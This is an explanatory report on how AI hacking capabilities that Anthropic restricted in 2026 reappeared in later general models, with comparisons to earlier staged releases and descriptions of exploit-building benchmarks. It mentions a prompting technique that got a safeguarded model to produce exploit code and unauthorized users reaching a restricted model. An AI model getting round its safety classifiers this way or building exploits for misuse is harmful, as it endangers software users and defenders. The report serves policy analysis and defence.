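# When restricted AI capabilities return in the next general-purpose model

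## What does restricting an AI capability mean?

Restricting an AI capability can mean limiting who may use a model or limiting what the model will do for them. The AI company Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model was so skilled at breaking into software that the company gave it to only about 50 organisations. On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release but blocked certain requests, including requests for help with hacking.

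Whether the restricted capability came back on 9 June therefore depends on what one counts, and other companies' models complicate the count further.

### Basic terms

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, built for many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security to a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Anthropic had no separate hacking component to leave out, so it had to either withhold the whole model or block access to its hacking skills.

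In a restricted preview, only selected, vetted users can use a model or some of its abilities. A general release is open to any paying or registered user, usually with safeguards against misuse. A company can train the model to decline dangerous requests, run separate AI systems that block them, or check past use for suspicious patterns. A successor is a later generally released model, from the same company or another, that reaches the restricted model's level. The lag is the time from the restricted preview to the successor's release. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The company cannot withdraw access afterwards.

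A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is a working way to abuse it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainer does not yet know about. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are different skills, as two cases in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) show. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into an exploit. In the operating system FreeBSD, it found a 17-year-old vulnerability and then, with no human help, wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server running the system's file-sharing service. Exploit-building worried the company most, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,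 2026) names it as one of the main reasons for the restriction.

Security skills are also dual use, meaning the same ability serves defenders and attackers. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might send a model the same request to look for flaws in the same program, and the wording would not show who sent it.

### Underlying and available capability

Underlying capability is what a model can do with its safeguards off. Available capability is what an ordinary user can get from the model with its safeguards on.

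Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day, and Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. If a vetted security researcher asks Mythos 5 for an exploit for a known flaw, it will work on one. Fable 5 has the same underlying capability, but when an ordinary customer sends it the same request, a safety classifier (a separate AI system that detects risky requests) diverts the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

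In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards on made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. The tests did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a large omission because available capability depends on how strict the classifier is, how capable the weaker model is and how hard the user tries. Amazon researchers soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce exploit code. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same, so the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier lowered Fable 5's available capability without a new underlying model, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers doing routine work.

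The gap between the two measures varies by subject. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for the general product, Fable 5.2, and 75.3% for the restricted one, Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. A scientist without special access therefore loses very little on such tasks. For cybersecurity, the company lists only the Mythos score.

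A reported lag is close to meaningless unless it is labelled as a lag in underlying or available capability. Mythos-level hacking skill reached general release as an underlying capability in 63 days, but if the safeguards held, it was not generally available that day.

Limits on who can use a model can also fail if people gain access without permission, which doesn't require tricking a classifier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

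### Four routes back

A restricted capability can return in the same model with safeguards, the company's next general model, a rival's general model, or an open-weight model. The table shows these routes on one timeline. Every lag starts on 7 April 2026 and is measured by underlying capability.

| Date | Route | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 April 2026 | A rival's general model | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 23 days at most |
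| 9 June 2026 | The same model with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 63 days |
| By 6 October 2026 | The company's next general model | Claude Opus 5.5 | 182 days at most |
| No settled date | An open-weight model | None named here | A few months, if the usual gap holds |

OpenAI released a rival to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, before Anthropic released a Mythos-level model for general use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest it had examined. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it was only the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's simulated multi-stage attack on a company network, though that network had no active defences. On 30 April the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available.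 The 23-day gap is therefore an upper limit, since it runs to the evaluation and not to the model's earlier release. The gap is also weak evidence of what ordinary users could do with the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted users, so an ordinary subscriber may well have got less out of GPT-5.5 than the institute's testers did.

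Nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have changed that date. Addressing this route requires a shared standard or a law that binds several companies at once.

With Fable 5 the position is nearly the reverse, because the company that imposed the restriction also runs the safeguards that replace it. It can test them, repair them and, if they fail badly, switch the model off. Anthropic did suspend Fable 5 for everyone from 12 June to 1 July, after the US government placed export controls on it. (Strictly, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and not with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.)

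A company's own ordinary product line is easier to overlook. Claude Opus 5.5 is not in the Mythos class, yet with its safeguards off it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. It also led by 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. The comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect, resting on Anthropic's statements that Mythos 5 roughly matched or beat the Preview and that Mythos 5.1 improved on earlier models. The date in the table is when Anthropic listed Opus 5.5 in its programme for vetted security teams, so the model may have appeared earlier. Not every new general model is a successor. Opus 4.8 came out in late May and was weak enough for Anthropic to use as Fable 5's fallback. A company can only know whether a general model is a successor by testing it against the restricted one before release, whatever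 its name.

The arrival date is hardest to estimate for open-weight models. Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, says open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leading companies. If that gap held for hacking skill, they would match Mythos Preview in the second half of 2026, but his remark is about capability in general, not exploit-building. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, though the forecast covers closed models as well as open ones.

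Once a model's files are public, users can strip out the safeguards, so its available capability is nearly the same as its underlying capability. No company can recall the model. The remaining defenses are to have fixed important software before the release, and to detect and contain attacks on other software.

All four dates would change if one measured a different skill. In May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) also cited an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when the user supplied more scaffolding, the instructions and tools that guide a model through a task. The lag for finding flaws may therefore have been close to zero for skilled users, but this does not extend to building exploits.

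### What a restriction is for

One reason to restrict an AI capability is to give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. Carlini and colleagues give this as the aim of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. When they wrote, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found had no fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, and that they use the "patch gap", the period in which many machines have yet to install the fix. The time given to defenders should therefore last until the machines have the update, which can be long after a model has found the flaw.

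A company may also restrict a capability while it builds safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview, but set a goal of releasing models of its class once the company could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try the new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. This kind of restriction ends when the company judges its safeguards strong enough, and an outsider may find that judgement hard to follow. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported the company's claim of "swift progress". On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed sufficiently robust safeguards, but a week later it declared its safeguards ready.

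Restriction also gives people time to learn what the model can do. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document of test results released with the model, Anthropic promised to use its findings in deciding how to release later models. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit-building in April was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview, and academic researchers produced two harder ones over about the next month.

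These purposes may be achieved at different times. Anthropic considered its safeguards finished on 9 June. A week earlier, it had said that checking and repairing flaws was still the bottleneck, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the best tools. After a general release with safeguards, the defenders' remaining time depends on the safeguards working. If Fable 5's safeguards fail, the release will cut short the defensive window, the period in which defenders can use a capability before it becomes widely available. The window stays open if they hold, because attackers gain nothing new.

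### Commercial and capacity motives

Critics have suggested practical and commercial reasons for restricting a model. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, quotes Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, who shared the concern about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve Mythos at scale. Another of Nolan's interviewees called the programme excellent brand-building. *Release tension* (2026) adds that locking a model makes it harder for rivals to copy by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs) and weakens independent apps, which cannot build on it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to build better products than anyone else, though it would give up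 the income from selling access. The end of a restriction can also look commercial. Fortune (2026) observed that Fable 5 appeared just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing.

None of this rules out a safety motive. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but still thinks the extra time for trusted teams is a reasonable trade-off. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, but complains that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that they keep turning out to be good for business. If that is right, the company's sincerity can't settle the question, and we have to look at its conduct.

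A company short of computing power limits every kind of work until more chips arrive, while one worried about misuse limits particular tasks however many chips it has. Anthropic's June release contained both kinds of limit. Subscribers were to have Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, then pay by use until capacity allowed otherwise. The hacking restrictions were not tied to capacity. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted users even though it cost the same as Fable 5 and ran on the same underlying model, so a shortage of chips cannot explain that restriction. A shortage may partly explain the April decision, because Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5 later did, and Anthropic withheld it from the public for every purpose, including harmless ones.

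Commercial motives are harder to isolate. One sign is the choice of users, since a company that fears attacks should favour those whose software many people depend on, whether or not they spend much. Anthropic's list included the Linux Foundation and other maintainers of free software, and when it expanded the programme in June it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. This fits a safety motive, but the list also included Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which are critical to defend but also very attractive customers. Fable 5's block on distillation is even more ambiguous. Anthropic justifies it by saying that copies could circulate without safeguards, but the block also protects the company from cheaper competitors, so either motive could explain it.

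## What happened after earlier staged releases?

People were suspicious of developers' motives for withholding models even before Mythos Preview. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model, in February 2019. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. OpenAI later held back an image generator in 2022 and a voice cloner in 2024. Others matched GPT-2 in about six months and the image generator in about four, and they were already selling voice cloning before OpenAI's restriction began.

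### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening with a page of coherent prose. However, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others. On 14 February it published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

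OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting in February with a version that had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. Synced (2019) dates the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 5 November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models tended to write more reliably, so the company could study each size before releasing the next.

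OpenAI wrote in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to talk. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, soon tried. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600–800 of spending and a large amount of computing time donated by Google. He planned to publish on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and after talking to other researchers he held back. His copy also performed poorly, scoring 109 on a word-prediction test where lower scores are better and GPT-2 scored 8.6. In his *Addendum* (2019), he doubted that it was as dangerous as even OpenAI's smallest version.

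Two master's students at Brown University did publish a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Neither student had worked on language models before. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) mentioned their open version on 29 August, so the lag measured by underlying capability was at most 196 days. The lag measured by available capability was about the same, since anyone could download the files.

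By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet when it released the 774-million-parameter version, nobody had published a model of the full size. Several groups could therefore copy GPT-2 well before the public had access to a full-size model. Some of the delay came from restraint by other developers, including the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which also staged the release of Grover, a similar model.

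OpenAI and four partner institutions studied GPT-2 during its staged release. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave text from the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If a platform wrongly flagged 5% of a million human-written posts, it would label 50,000 of them as machine-generated.

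### What the misuse review could and could not see

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into low-skilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale abuse. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers attributed the interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so publicity about the restriction may have attracted some of the people the restriction was meant to keep away.

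This evidence is of little use for judging state agencies or organised criminals, who rarely plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Perfect monitoring would not have shown whether the delay prevented harm either. We would expect little misuse if the delay worked, but also if GPT-2 was not much use to spammers, and the review did find that getting consistently convincing messages out of it still took a lot of human supervision. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with what would have happened had OpenAI released everything in February. The closest comparison is the period of about ten weeks between the Brown release and OpenAI's own, when anyone could download a model of the full size. OpenAI still reported no significant move towards misuse in November. The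 model was therefore probably less dangerous than feared, which does not show that the delay prevented harm. However, ten weeks is short, and the monitoring had the same blind spots.

### Keeping the model on the company's servers

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set out an alternative to releasing a model's files. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, lets people use it remotely, limits what they can do with it and stops them from altering or copying it. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 depend on this arrangement.

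Other early proposals addressed who should get access first. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting partners once and then giving them several models on the same terms, much as trusted access programmes do now. They also warned that each extra partner makes a leak more likely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users, because testers picked by the company may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length for the stages and estimated that substantial research on social effects takes anywhere from several weeks to years.

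### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

OpenAI used structured access for DALL-E 2, which makes realistic images from written descriptions. The worries included faked events and sexual images of real people. OpenAI withheld the model's files and opened a preview in April 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. From May it added up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. On 20 July it announced invitations for a million more people (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022), and in late September it removed the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

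OpenAI made good use of these months. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images had been flagged as possible violations and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or under 2 images in 10,000. By July OpenAI was rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and blocking attempts to depict public figures. It had also changed how the system depicted people after early users pointed out biases. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew strongly criticized OpenAI in a 2022 essay but knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive material from DALL-E 2.

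None of these measures applied to Stable Diffusion, a comparable model from the start-up Stability AI. Stability AI released it publicly on 22 August (Willison, 2022), about four months after OpenAI's preview began and five weeks before OpenAI dropped its waiting list. The crucial difference from DALL-E, Willison notes, was that Stability AI "released the whole thing". The model ran on a good home graphics card. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier included by default, but users could turn it off.

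Stability AI also staged its release, offering the files to researchers first after a test with more than 10,000 users, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The files leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that users of the forum 4chan reportedly made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* describes sexual abuse images of babies and toddlers, which people sold online. It also notes that developers could remove the protections Stability AI added in July 2023 or use an older version.

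The lag was about four months, measured by underlying capability. DALL-E 2's available capability stayed much lower because its filters kept working, but the filters restricted only OpenAI's own customers.

Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible for the copy. OpenAI's paper gave many details of the method, its risk report barely mentioned imitators, and a successful demonstration makes it easier to raise money for a rival. Stability AI named both DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen as influences, but it built mainly on image research by the start-up Runway and a university group in Munich, so it might well have built its tool without OpenAI. Casper and colleagues concede that such a tool was probably inevitable, but they object to how soon it came.

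### Voice Engine, 2024

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The tool raised fears of impersonation. Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire was already investigating robocalls that had reached thousands of voters with an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. OpenAI let only a small group of partners create custom voices, and they agreed to get consent from anyone they imitated and to disclose that the voices were artificial. OpenAI had been selling developers access to six preset voices from the same system since November 2023, so the restriction applied only to custom voices.

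Fortune noted that several start-ups already offered voice cloning, some of it to the public, so there was no lag to measure between OpenAI's restricted release and its rivals' products. OpenAI nevertheless kept the restriction, and Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) relays a March 2025 report that Voice Engine was still in limited preview.

OpenAI wanted others to use the delay in releasing Voice Engine to prepare for voice cloning. Maginative's *OpenAI Previews Voice Engine, And Shares Perspective on Synthetic Voice Technology* lists its requests, which included ending the use of voices as proof of identity for access to sensitive information, protecting people's rights over their own voices and developing ways to trace where a recording came from. Unlike DALL-E 2's filters, these measures would help against misuse of any company's product,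 but OpenAI could only request them. Cloned voices remain a problem. The AI Incident Database lists a Russia-linked campaign in September 2026 that reportedly used imitations of celebrities against Democratic candidates for the US Senate. Because so many other suppliers offer voice cloning, such cases can't show whether holding back Voice Engine prevented any harm.

The dates below compare underlying capability.

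| Model | Date restricted | Date matched | Matched by | Was the delay used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | By 29 August 2019 | Two master's students at Brown University | Yes, for research on readers, propaganda and detection |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 22 August 2022, with a leak days earlier | Stability AI's Stable Diffusion | Yes, but mainly for OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | Before the restriction | Several start-ups | OpenAI asked others to prepare, with no clear result |

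### Is restriction futile?

Gokaslan and colleagues thought that if two students could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that withholding it mainly hurt the researchers who needed it to detect fake text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the delay did little good in GPT-2's case, but she saw some value in the precedent.

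The complaint that staged release held back countermeasures is only partly right. In May 2019 OpenAI published text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, so outsiders could train detectors without having the full model. OpenAI built its best detector on a different model, RoBERTa, which did better than a version of GPT-2 of the same capacity. But defenders needed GPT-2 itself to prepare for attackers who trained it further. In one test, a detector's accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version of GPT-2 trained further on Amazon reviews. Selected researchers could do this kind of work under the partnership agreements, but other defenders had to wait.

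In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a better test for whether to publish, based on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication most helps attackers who can use a model but can't build one. A state agency may train its own GPT-2 and a novice may be unable to run a published copy, but a moderately skilled spammer gains a lot. Two students did train their own version, but that doesn't mean every spammer would have succeeded.

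For defenders, the effect of publication depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on it and how hard it is to distribute. With software flaws, the maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it, so publishing a flaw after a short delay often helps defenders. Gokaslan used the comparison with software to criticise OpenAI, saying that security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many abuses of AI have no patch. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited our habit of recognising people by their voices, which would be very hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more often in AI than in software.

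They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon, because any researcher could make it. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is sound advice for a field that is willing to cooperate, but OpenAI had no way to make Stability AI follow it.

The futility argument is strongest for Voice Engine, whose rivals were already on the market. It goes too far for GPT-2, because the public got access to the full model months later. Even if nobody uses the extra time, a delay protects potential deepfake victims while it lasts. But it only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time for work that still protects people once others have copied the capability. OpenAI's research on GPT-2 provided some of that lasting protection, but its work on DALL-E 2 mostly didn't.

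### What is different in 2026

None of the three earlier models had a measured ability to break into hardened systems. OpenAI feared persuasive fakes, and in 2019 Solaiman and colleagues thought it was unclear how to compare two language models' potential for misuse. By April 2026, Anthropic could cite Mythos Preview's working exploit for FreeBSD. Companies can now test whether a successor has the same skill before they release it, instead of waiting for signs of abuse on public forums.

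Those forums would also be a worse guide now. Unlike a faked article, an exploit can do harm without deceiving anyone. The skilled groups that OpenAI could not observe in 2019 could do the most with an exploit.

Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is more encouraging about software flaws, because defenders can repair them more easily than other weaknesses. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security for GPT-2, but that release gave defenders nothing to patch. Early access to Mythos Preview gave them flaws to fix, and each fix protects the machines that install it, whichever company's model an attacker uses.

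## How quickly did restricted cyber capabilities reappear in 2026?

The hacking skills that Anthropic restricted in April came back within weeks as an underlying capability. Seven months later, the company still blocked ordinary users from building exploits, the most dangerous of these skills. It let everyone use a less dangerous skill, finding flaws in source code, after 108 days.

The table dates the main releases and counts the days since Mythos Preview.

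| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted users | 0 |
| About 23 April | GPT-5.5 | General | About 16 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) | 63 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | General | 108 |
| By the end of July | GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 115 at most |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | General (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) | 147 |
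| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | General | 149 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 168 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 174 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | General (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) | 216 |

According to R&D World, GPT-5.5 launched about two weeks after Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was selling the model a week before the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two weeks before listing it in its programme for vetted security teams.

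From June onwards, Anthropic released each Mythos model on the same day as a Fable model with the same underlying model. The underlying lag within each pair is zero by design, so it does not show how fast other models are catching up. Measuring that requires comparing separate models using tests of hacking skill.

### How testers measure hacking skill

Most of the tests give a model a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working exploit. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, with its normal defences on, and the patch that fixes the flaw. According to Anthropic, the test checks for 16 capabilities, or "flags", in five tiers. Triggering the flaw earns only the lowest flags. The top tier requires arbitrary code execution, which means the model can run any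 code it likes on the target. A program checks each exploit several times with the memory rearranged, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that leaked once.

Anthropic found that every model it compared on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain an attack. The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, while no other model in that comparison reached it on any.

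Anthropic and Mozilla built a similar test from 50 groups of crashes in Mozilla's Firefox 147 browser. The model has to choose a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and several other defences, so a success is only part of a real attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic counted 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview.

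Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them. It is named after a Google project that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to make them crash. Anthropic gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 of these programs, with no clues about where a flaw might be. The score rises from 0.2 for a memory crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

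*ExploitGym* has the widest range of targets, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In each task, the model must use a flaw to run unauthorised code and read a secret it could not otherwise reach. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

AISI tests whole attacks in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. In both ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and faces no defenders.

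These are the main results. A dash means that no comparable score is given here.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16, with prompts to keep trying | 9.90 | 5.51 | – | – | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench, average flags without those prompts | 9.55 | 4.30 | – | – | 11.80 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits (250 attempts for the last three models) | 181 | – | 221 | 131 | 245 |
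| OSS-Fuzz, share of attempts that found a flaw | – | – | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full takeovers of a program | – | – | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs out of 10 | 3, later 6 | 2, later 3 | – | – | – |
| Cooling Tower, completed runs out of 10 | 0, later 3 | 0 | – | – | – |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws as often as the two restricted models but took full control of a program far less often.

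### Was Mythos Preview a real jump?

Sceptics have mostly based their case on GPT-5.5, which Schneier described as equal to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's 95 shorter tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it averaged 71.4% on the expert-level ones, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Some sceptics added that Anthropic's caution looks excessive because GPT-5.5 went on sale two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced and no cyber catastrophe followed.

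In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals are wide and overlap.

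Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during development, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a later, much stronger checkpoint. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3, and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The gap between the two models is weak evidence of a difference in skill because each had only ten runs. If two equally skilled models completed nine of twenty runs between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

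ExploitBench gives much stronger evidence, since luck can hardly explain 21 flaws against two. Different test conditions might explain some of the gap. Anthropic turns off all safeguards for its own runs and warns that the results may not be comparable with other companies' scores, which were earned under normal product conditions. If GPT-5.5's safeguards were on, it may have lost points by refusing. But refusals would have to explain nearly the whole gap for the two models to be equal, which seems unlikely. Mythos Preview was probably well ahead at building exploits, so GPT-5.5 was not a full successor. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards.

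Within 115 days, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a broadly available general model, had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reports the ExploitBench scores that OpenAI published with the model: 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5.

If Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead of a steady trend, other models should have needed until about November to catch up. Either its lead was near the low end of Epoch AI's range or progress sped up. AISI had seen signs of a speed-up before April. It measures the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether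 they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. In September, Anthropic concluded from its index of general capability that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once and that later models had improved at about the old pace. However, that index covers all kinds of work, and hacking skill may have progressed differently.

The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

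The software library curl is a better comparison because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. By Epoch AI's count, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. In the online discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a commenter from the security start-up AISLE wrote that its system had later found six more zero-days in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. AISLE sells a competing product, and another participant called the comparison somewhat misleading. Someone else suggested that Mythos Preview found so little because curl is very secure, though that would not explain why it missed the six zero-days.

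Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real, which saves maintainers a lot of work. Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits therefore probably made it more useful for finding flaws, even if it didn't notice many more of them.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1

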